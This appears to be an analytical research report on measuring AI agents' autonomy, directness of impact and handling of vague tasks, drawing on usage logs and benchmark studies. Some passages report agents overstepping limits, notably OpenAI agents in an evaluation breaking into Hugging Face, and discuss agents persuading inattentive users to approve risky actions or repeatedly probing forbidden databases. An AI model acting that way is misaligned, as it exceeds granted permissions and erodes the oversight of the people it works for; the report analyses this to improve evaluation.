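Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix an online shop's checkout page. The agent divides the job into nine subtasks and runs 30 commands, six of which are consequential, such as one that changes the customer database. Consider two deployments with the same model, tools and finished code. In the first, the programmer has to approve every command. In the second, the software approves them automatically, but the agent stops once to ask which of two solutions the programmer prefers.

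| Measure | What it describes | Approval for every command | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Capability | 4 | 4 |
| Hardest task at 80% success | Capability | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| User's role | Granted autonomy | Probably level 1 | Level 3 |
| Permitted autonomy | Granted autonomy | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Human-gate rate | Granted autonomy | 100% | 0% |
| Composite score, equal weights | Exercised autonomy | 0.45 | 0.90 |
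| Longest time without a person | Exercised autonomy | 20 seconds | 12 minutes |

The original request counts as a tenth task in the composite scores. The agent creates nine of the ten tasks in both deployments, but it consults the programmer on all ten in the first deployment and on only one in the second.

The first deployment is hard to place among the user's roles, but level 1 seems closest because the agent can't act until the programmer agrees. However, the agent also plans the work, which is typical of level 3. The programmer approves actions, as at level 4, but a level 4 agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something important. The second deployment is at level 3, because the agent asks which solution the programmer prefers and the programmer can redirect it. It would be at level 4 if it stopped only when it was stuck or about to do something important.

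ExxonMobil's scale might not separate the deployments. At level 3, a supervised agent can act without approval if people can reverse its actions, and Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent's saved changes as an example of reversible actions. If the agent can permanently delete customer records, or if nobody is supervising it, automatic approval puts it at level 4.

A third deployment could require approval only for the six consequential commands. The human-gate rate would again be 100%, although the programmer would answer six requests instead of 30. If those commands belonged to three of the ten tasks, the composite score would be 0.80, much closer to the score for the deployment with automatic approval. The composite score gives a question about a font the same weight as one about the database, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would think the programmer had given up most of their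 control.

### Anthropic's usage data

Researchers can use usage logs to study how much autonomy agents exercise in ordinary work. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions, including samples of about 500,000 sessions, and 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built. The Claude Code data cover whole jobs but come from one product. The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine them only one at a time and couldn't reconstruct the jobs they belonged to.

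Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users may have brought different work, and that people may have returned from hobby projects to more limited tasks after the holidays.

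So a small number of turns became much longer, while the typical turn hardly changed. The increase was also smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It notes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But it acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long tasks take humans. If Claude finished a five-hour human job in 42 minutes, that one job would produce both figures.

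Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every command can stop Claude by refusing one rather than interrupting. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who trusted Claude from the start may have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

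Claude also limited its own exercised autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical context | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
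| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval, so an evaluator who counted only those requests would miss most of the times Claude involved a person. But the number of stops doesn't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments, since it may have asked unnecessary questions and continued when it should have stopped.

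Among customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The rate can be lower on complex tasks even if an agent asks more questions during them, because those tasks can take more steps. For example, a person might be involved in 9 of the 10 steps in a short job and 67 of the 100 steps in a long one.

Claude rated the tool calls for both risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two average ratings clearly differed for some kinds of work.

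| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine system monitoring | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trading | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Few types of action scored high on both, and Anthropic believes many of the riskiest were security tests. Overall, 80% of tool calls seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

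### Limits of the data

Most of these results depend on Claude's judgment of how people use Claude. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. The 73% is therefore probably too high. If Claude made this mistake in 10% of the calls that really involved nobody, the true figure would be 70%:

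(0.73 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.70

Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data themselves. They often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer's employees reviewed it later. Counting tool calls gives more weight to long jobs. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results before using them. Lawyers and doctors may have more trouble catching an agent's mistakes.

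The data also come from a single company, which sells the agents it is studying. Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The argument may be right, but other developers' logs would test it better. A later Anthropic study covered a longer period, with about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it did not include other developers' data.

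Another option is to ask people who work with agents to rate the agents' autonomy. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who had built a language model with the help of AI agents did this for different parts of the work. They rated autonomy higher for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the model's architecture or learning algorithms. Nine colleagues on one project are a very small sample, but unlike Claude, they knew what had happened before and after each action.

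### Can autonomy and capability be separated?

The two deployments of the coding agent are the simplest argument for measuring autonomy separately from capability. The same model can work at many levels of autonomy, and changing its settings can move it between them in seconds. The calculator agent also shows that a system needs very little skill to work unsupervised.

The beer game is weaker evidence than it seems that autonomy is independent of capability. Trumpler and colleagues drew that conclusion after finding only a weak link between autonomy and costs. Higher autonomy scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. But the researchers varied the prompts rather than the model's ability, so the experiment couldn't show whether more capable agents end up with more autonomy.

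People seem to hand over the work that agents do well. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy and capability are still separate properties, but the autonomy an agent exercises may rise with its capability even if nobody changes its permissions.

A harder problem is that approval can become a formality. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every request would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the user will probably start approving requests without reading them. The settings and the human-gate rate stay the same, but the user no longer makes the decisions. More capable agents make this worse if they work faster or use methods the user doesn't understand.

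Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4, and warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that an agent that can earn money alone is about as risky as one that needs a single click to do it. An evaluator could measure whether approval works by adding harmful commands to a test and calculating the share that the user rejects, or the catch rate. A profile should include both the catch rate and the human-gate rate. If the user has to approve every command but rejects only 10 of 50 harmful ones, the human-gate rate is 100% and the catch rate is 20%.

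Competition may also make autonomy less of a free choice. When an agent needs constant correction, asking for approval adds little delay. Once it can finish a job in ten minutes, an hour's wait for approval becomes the main delay. A company whose rivals let their agents work overnight has a reason to remove the approval step. Gwern similarly argued that tools would lose out to agents. Anthropic's data can't test this because they don't compare companies. The smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns suggests that users don't loosen control as soon as a better model arrives, but it is compatible with competitive pressure that builds slowly. An outside limit, such as the autonomy certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose, could reduce that pressure if it applied to every competitor.

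The most serious difficulty is that agents don't always stay within their permissions. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exercising autonomy that nobody had granted them. A limit that holds for a weak agent may fail for one that can find a security flaw or guess a password, so how well a limit works depends partly on the agent's capability.

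Evaluators should therefore record how a permission is enforced as well as what it allows. An instruction not to open the customer database works only if the agent obeys it, while an account without access to the database keeps the agent out even if it ignores the instruction. The logs should also list every action outside the agent's permissions, including blocked attempts. An agent that tried and failed to open the database 50 times has exercised no more autonomy than one that never tried, but its owner should be much less willing to give it access.

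## Measuring direct impact and underspecified tasks

Autonomy matters less if an agent can't change anything. A calendar agent that can only read appointments can't cancel one, even if nobody supervises it. So a profile also needs a score for directness of impact, one of the dimensions Chan and colleagues proposed.

### Reading, analysing and acting

To measure directness, an evaluator can list an agent's tools and record what each one does, whether a person has to do something before it has an effect, and whether anyone can undo that effect. An office assistant might have these tools:

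| Tool | What it does | Who acts before the effect | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the company's files | Reads | The user, who uses the results | Nothing to undo |
| Forecast next month's sales | Analyses | A manager, who sets the budget | Yes, until the money is spent |
| Edit a shared document | Acts | Nobody | Yes, from an earlier version |
| Email a customer | Acts | Nobody | No |
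| Pay a supplier | Acts | The user, who approves the payment | Sometimes, through the bank |

The last three tools all act, but they differ a lot in how much harm a mistake could do. The type of tool can also be misleading. A tool that fetches web pages only reads, but an agent that puts a password in the address reveals it to whoever runs the site.

Whether people can undo an action often depends on how soon they notice it. Suppose an agent lowers the price of a £200 coat to £20. Staff can restore the price in a minute, but if the shop sells ten coats an hour and they take six hours to notice, the mistake costs £10,800. Anthropic judged tool calls one at a time, so its estimate of how many were irreversible can't account for such delays. An evaluator could reproduce the agent's mistakes in a copy of the system, then measure how long people take to notice and repair them, and what they can't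 recover.

### A survey of agent tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one that reads a calendar and one that adds events to it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 such tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

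Stein searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that described themselves as MCP servers, and added servers from a registry called Smithery. He then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and anything that wasn't a working server with clearly described tools, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. A database search counts as perception, a calculation as reasoning and a stock trade as action. Human experts who labelled samples themselves agreed with Claude 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7, which is above the usual threshold of 0.6. Agreement was much lower, with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server works in a narrow environment, such as one company's software, or an open one, such as the whole web.

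Action tools rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because tools that control a browser or a whole computer became more popular. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24%, which hardly changes the trend. Among servers from registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

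Stein measures usage by downloads, but could find download counts for only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent used it. The data also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

Another problem is that Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose 100 people install a browser server with two reading tools and eight action tools, and another 100 install a search server with one reading tool. That counts as 800 uses of action tools out of 1,100, or 73%, although half of the people installed a server that can only read. The rise among companies' servers depends on the same assumption, so it doesn't resolve the problem. In addition, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads on NPM, one of the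 two download sites, so misclassifying one of them could noticeably change the result.

The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install software that lets agents act, but much weaker evidence of how often agents do act. The 65% isn't the share of agents' tool calls that change something.

### Occupations and payments

Stein also matched tools to the jobs they help with. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

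He estimated the stakes using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Most action tools help with jobs in the middle of this scale, such as managing computer systems. Finance is an exception, with more action tools for high-stakes jobs than expected from the overall pattern. But the rating describes the job rather than the tool. Medical tools, for example, tend to process images rather than authorise prescriptions, so a doctor's rating would exaggerate their stakes.

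Payment servers show how to grade directness more finely. Stein separated servers that only show payment information from those that create a payment link, pay through a company such as PayPal, or make the payment themselves. A link does nothing until somebody follows it, and a payment company may be able to refund a mistake, but a direct transfer of cryptocurrency may have no such safeguard. The number of servers that can carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

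A list of tools is less informative for agents that control a browser. Tools for open environments rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved the ability to act. The same click tool can play a video or close a bank account, so an evaluator has to check which accounts the browser is logged in to. Agents may also write tools themselves. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and a tool an agent writes for a single job may never appear in a public registry.

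### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine how much a system can change with the type of environment it acts in. Minor impact is local, temporary and limited. Intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. In a simulated environment, the system stays within fixed boundaries and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it can move or change objects itself.

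| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A chatbot that occasionally advises a chemist would get a 2 for minor impact in a mediated environment. It would get a 3 if the chemist let it move test tubes with a robot arm, and a 4 if it could permanently change how the laboratory runs.

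Apart from the top row, each step down or to the right adds one point. The matrix therefore adds two ordinal scales, so the step from simulated to mediated counts the same as the step from minor to intermediate impact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as a rough guide, accept that the weights may need to change, and suggest adding factors such as speed, scale and reversibility.

The order of the columns is a bigger problem. To show why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that makes trades worth millions. But the matrix has no obvious column for the second system. It uses real money, so it isn't simulated. It needs no human intermediary, so it isn't mediated, and it doesn't handle objects, so it isn't physical. An evaluator who chose the mediated column and intermediate impact would give it a 3, the same score as a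 robot vacuum cleaner with minor impact in a physical environment.

A persuasive chatbot could score even lower than the vacuum cleaner. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about a medicine, and its bad advice leads one in a thousand, or 10,000 people, to stop taking it. Each of them decided what to do, so the chatbot's effect is mediated by humans, and a rater who considered one conversation at a time would give it a 2. Human mediation reduces the danger only if people can recognise bad advice.

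Even tasks in the simulated column aren't always safe. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working inside an evaluation. A simulation's results can also matter outside it, for example when engineers build a bridge that an agent tested only on a computer.

Physical systems deserve special attention because they can injure people and a crash can't be undone. But adding a digital column wouldn't be enough, because a digital environment can contain a playlist or a power station's controls. Keeping the degree of control and replacing the type of environment with separate entries for how many people the system can affect, how badly, how quickly and whether they can recover would be more useful. Those entries would clearly distinguish the trading program from the vacuum cleaner.

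### Empowerment as an alternative

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring a system's control by its empowerment, the number of bits by which its actions can influence what it later observes. Suppose an agent has four buttons, each of which should turn on a different light:

All four buttons work: log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Only one button works: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

In the second case, the agent can get only two results, one light or none.

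The proposed scale runs from 0 to 1, with minor impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact from 0.67, but there is no explanation of how to convert bits to this scale. One way is to divide the agent's bits by the maximum for that number of buttons. The agent with one working button would get 1 bit out of 2, or 0.5, which is intermediate. If someone added 12 more broken buttons, the maximum would rise to 4 bits and the score would fall to 0.25, which is minor, although the agent could still do the same things.

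*Empowerment* (2013) and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) use empowerment to measure what an agent could do rather than what it does. An agent that can delete a database gets credit for that ability even if it never uses it, which makes empowerment suitable for measuring direct impact.

When measuring empowerment, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) counts only the sequences of actions that an agent's budget allows. Suppose an agent could place eight different orders but can afford only two of them. Its empowerment is 3 bits if the evaluator ignores the budget and 1 bit if not, so an owner can reduce it by setting a spending limit.

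For language models, even counting the results of actions is hard, because the same situation can be described in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gets around this by turning text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. A program is then trained to recognise which later observation followed from the current one, with and without knowing the agent's action. The more it helps the program to know the action, the more influence the action probably had.

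They tested this on a grid of 25 squares. An agent shut in by fixed boxes could only move back and forth between two squares and had very little empowerment. An agent with a way out had more, and one surrounded by boxes it could push had the most. Across the grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates ranked situations much as exact calculations did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

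Song and colleagues measure the influence of the actions an agent actually takes, and propose this measure as a proxy for general capability. It correlated strongly with success, including in tests of web browsing and tool use. This makes it less useful for measuring directness, because a clumsy agent would score lower than a skilled one with the same tools and permissions.

It can also miss a very consistent agent. A trading program that always sells when prices fall would get 0 bits at that moment, like the agent in the maze that always visited the cue, even if its sales crashed the market. The method may be more useful for monitoring, because actions with high empowerment often marked turning points in an agent's work. A reviewer with limited time could read those parts of the log first.

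### Unspecified methods and unspecified goals

The damage an agent can do with its tools also depends on how much of the task it has to work out. An instruction can leave the method open, the goal open, or both. "Book a train that reaches Leeds before noon for under £60" leaves the agent to choose the route, but anyone can check whether it succeeded. Given "Sort out my trip to Leeds", the agent also has to work out whether the user wants a hotel and how much they would pay for one.

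Chan and colleagues' definition of underspecification covers only the method, because it assumes the goal is already given. Mistakes about the method can be easier to detect than mistakes about the goal. An agent that chooses a bad route arrives late and the user notices, but one that misunderstands the goal may book a hotel nobody wanted and report that the job is done.

### Asking, guessing and failing

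Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied what coding agents do when a task leaves out important details. They used 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automatic tests to check whether an agent has fixed the code. GPT-4o rewrote each problem as a short summary, removing details such as error messages and pieces of code.

The agents worked on the full problems, on the summaries alone, and on the summaries with a simulated user who knew the full problem. This user, also played by GPT-4o, answered only from the original text and the list of files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't there, it told the agent that it didn't have the information.

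All six models solved significantly more problems when the researchers required them to ask questions, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full problems, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing each model with its own performance on full problems helps separate how well it uses the user's answers from its coding skill. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%.

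In another experiment, the agents received a full problem or a summary of it and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt said that they could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one said that asking was critical to success. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model asked, calculated from that model's error rates.

| Model | Summary, neutral prompt | Full problem, neutral prompt | Summary, strong prompt | Full problem, strong prompt |
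|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that recognises missing information should ask questions much more often when given a summary than when given the full problem. With the strong prompt, the gap was 79 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and one point for Llama, which asked questions in nearly every case. Counting questions alone would make Llama seem the most careful.

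Agents that didn't ask for missing details sometimes solved the task anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code extensively and tried several solutions. This cost so much that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the 500 summaries when there was no user to ask. Qwen 3 Coder used prior knowledge to fill in missing details, and often guessed correctly. But these problems are public, so their solutions may have been in a model's training data, and its guesses could be much worse on a company's private code.

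Asking good questions also required exploring the code first. The two Claude Sonnet models did this and asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about things they couldn't find out for themselves. Qwen asked roughly six. Llama asked fewer than three, often too vague to be useful.

The summaries are probably harder than most vague requests, because real requests more often include some code or an error message. Vijayvargiya and colleagues admit that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. They also checked only an agent's first three turns for signs that it had noticed the gap, so they may have missed some later questions. The models are now old, and Claude Code does stop to ask in ordinary use. Newer training may improve this further. *Asking What Matters* (2026), for example, uses rewards to teach models to ask more useful questions about underspecified software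 tasks.

### The instruction and the system

Whether a task is underspecified depends partly on the instruction, since the same agent can receive a complete request or a vague one, and partly on the information available to the system. "Use the usual format" is a complete instruction for an agent that has last month's report, but not for one without access to it. Systems also handle gaps differently. A traditional program usually stops with an error if a required value is missing, while a language model can ask for it, look for it or make it up.

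The operator's instructions also affect the results. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the gap between summaries and full problems was 19 points with the neutral prompt, 67 with a moderate one that told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and 54 with the strong one. A score for how well a model handles vague requests therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompt was used.

A profile should record how much the instruction leaves unspecified separately from how the system handles that gap. To estimate the gap, an evaluator could give ten experts typical requests and the same files the agent has, then ask each to write down what would count as success. If nine agree, the goal is fairly clear, even if they would all use different methods. If they give six different answers, the agent has to choose among them or ask.

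When a task is underspecified, the evaluator could record how often the system asks for the missing information, finds it without asking, guesses or gives up, and how often it succeeds after each. The success rates partly measure capability. Two equally capable agents can differ in whether they ask or guess, so that choice is better evidence of agenticness.

Whether an agent should ask or guess also depends on its tools. Suppose an agent gets 200 vague requests to delete old customer records and guesses correctly 95% of the time. If it can only mark records for deletion, someone can correct the ten mistakes the next morning. If it deletes them permanently, the company loses the data in all ten cases. An evaluator could give an agent the same vague requests with each version of the tool and check whether it asks for clarification more often when deletion is permanent.

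## Testing whether the dimensions rise together

If systems that score high on one dimension also score high on the others, a single number would be almost as informative as a profile, and easier to use. This involves three separate questions: can a system score high on one dimension and low on another, do the scores correlate across systems, and does raising one score raise the others? Height and weight show how the answers can differ. Some tall people are light, but taller people are usually heavier, and an adult who eats more gets heavier without getting taller.

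One AI system that is high on one dimension and low on another is enough to show that the two don't have to rise together. Researchers need a representative sample of systems to show that the dimensions correlate, and an experiment or something close to it to show that raising one raises the other.

The dimensions don't always rise together. An agent with only a calculator can work alone all day, and a coding agent keeps its skills when its owner starts approving every command. The main exceptions are dimensions with overlapping definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define both efficacy and goal complexity partly by what a system is capable of, so a better model can raise both.

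### Six correlations from four systems

We can quickly calculate rank correlations between dimensions for the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored. A rank correlation is 1 if two dimensions put the systems in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. On autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5 has rank 1, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie for ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5, and Waymo has rank 4. The table shows how far each system's rank is from the average of 2.5.

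| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Waymo | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The products add up to 3, and the squares of the two columns add up to 4.5 and 5:

rank correlation = 3 / √(4.5 × 5) = 0.63

The same method gives the other five correlations.

| | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
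|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.63 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Efficacy | | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Goal complexity | | | 0.50 |

Four systems are too few to establish that efficacy and goal complexity are nearly the same dimension, or that more autonomous systems are less general, though the scores suggest both at face value. Randomly shuffling the goal complexity scores among the four systems would produce a correlation of 0.95 with efficacy one time in 12. For autonomy and efficacy, shuffling would produce a correlation of 0.63 or more one time in four. Even if the four were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 would run from about −0.84 to 0.99.

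Kasirzadeh and Gabriel picked the four systems to illustrate different kinds of system, not at random, and a different choice would change the result. A thermostat would get 3 for efficacy and 1 for goal complexity under their rules, and adding it lowers the correlation between the two dimensions from 0.95 to 0.50. The negative correlation between autonomy and generality comes entirely from ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo, since the other two systems have average ranks for autonomy.

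The same two people also invented the dimensions and gave all the scores, so their overall impression of a system could have influenced several of its scores. Changing a single score can also change the correlations a lot. If AlphaGo gets 3 for efficacy instead of 1, which a second rater could defend, the correlation between autonomy and efficacy rises to 1 and the one between efficacy and goal complexity falls to 0.50.

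### What benchmark scores have in common

Nobody has published profiles of hundreds of systems, but many benchmark scores are available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

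The first component accounted for about half of the variation. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share for n benchmarks would be:

share of first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

The first component would explain only 5% of the variance if the 20 benchmarks were unrelated, and about 53% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. The main weights in the actual component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a maths benchmark to 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions.

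The second component had positive weights for agentic tasks and negative ones for vision and advanced maths.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
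| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, which is why it is called "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest. The component measures whether a model is better at agentic tasks than its general capability would suggest, so a low score doesn't mean that GPT-5 was bad at them.

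There is some evidence that agentic skill is separate from other skills, but it is weak. Epoch AI compared the components with those in random data of the same shape and found the second component only borderline significant. Many models also had missing scores, and it filled these in from the five most similar models. This may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The general component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. A better test would be an unusual benchmark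 that no developer had trained for. If general capability predicted the scores, that would favour the deep world, but outsiders rarely know what developers have trained for.

Progress over time also exaggerates the correlations. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they are older. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with models, since those released years apart differ on almost any task. Profiles would be affected too. Suppose two agents from 2024 score (1, 2) and (2, 1) for autonomy and planning, while two from 2026 score (4, 5) and (5, 4). Within each year, the more autonomous agent scores lower for planning, but the rank correlation across all four agents is 0.6.

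Benchmarks measure capability, such as how well a model operates a computer when asked. They don't measure how much permission the model has or how hard it pursues a goal, so a general factor in benchmark scores is no reason to expect one in agenticness.

### Intelligence and coherence in a survey

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked more directly whether smarter systems are more goal-directed. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a very intelligent system would relentlessly pursue one goal. Sohl-Dickstein suspected the opposite, that more intelligent entities are more of a "hot mess".

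He recruited 14 people who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both. Four of them listed 60 entities (animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models). Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described as how well a "single fixed utility function" explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis, so this is a better design than having one team give every score.

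Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters also considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. The parts of that question can also have different answers. For example, a company may waste less effort on internal conflicts when it has ten employees than after it grows into a giant, but the giant is better at making money.

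Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may understand intelligent creatures less well. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less coherent because more of its actions puzzle us. The survey is therefore evidence of how 11 scientists see these entities, and only indirect evidence of how the entities behave.

Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent but more capable system could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein points out that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a consistent purpose. A system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it toward a consistent purpose has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 8 for a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80%.

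### Inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a coding agent repeatedly tries to fix a program, and a single automatic test scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

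| Pass rate | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With only one test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves is scored as more incoherent. With many tests, the measure can distinguish between agents that have the same error. An agent that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, while one that always passes half of the tests and always fails the rest scores 0.

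Hägele and colleagues ran each model at least 30 times per question. They used science and general knowledge questions, coding problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

Errors were less consistent on questions that took the models more reasoning or more actions. These questions are also harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but nearly the same pass rate, so the link between error-incoherence and pass rate can't explain the difference.

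Errors are less consistent when reasoning is longer, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A run may get long because the model has already become confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest ones.

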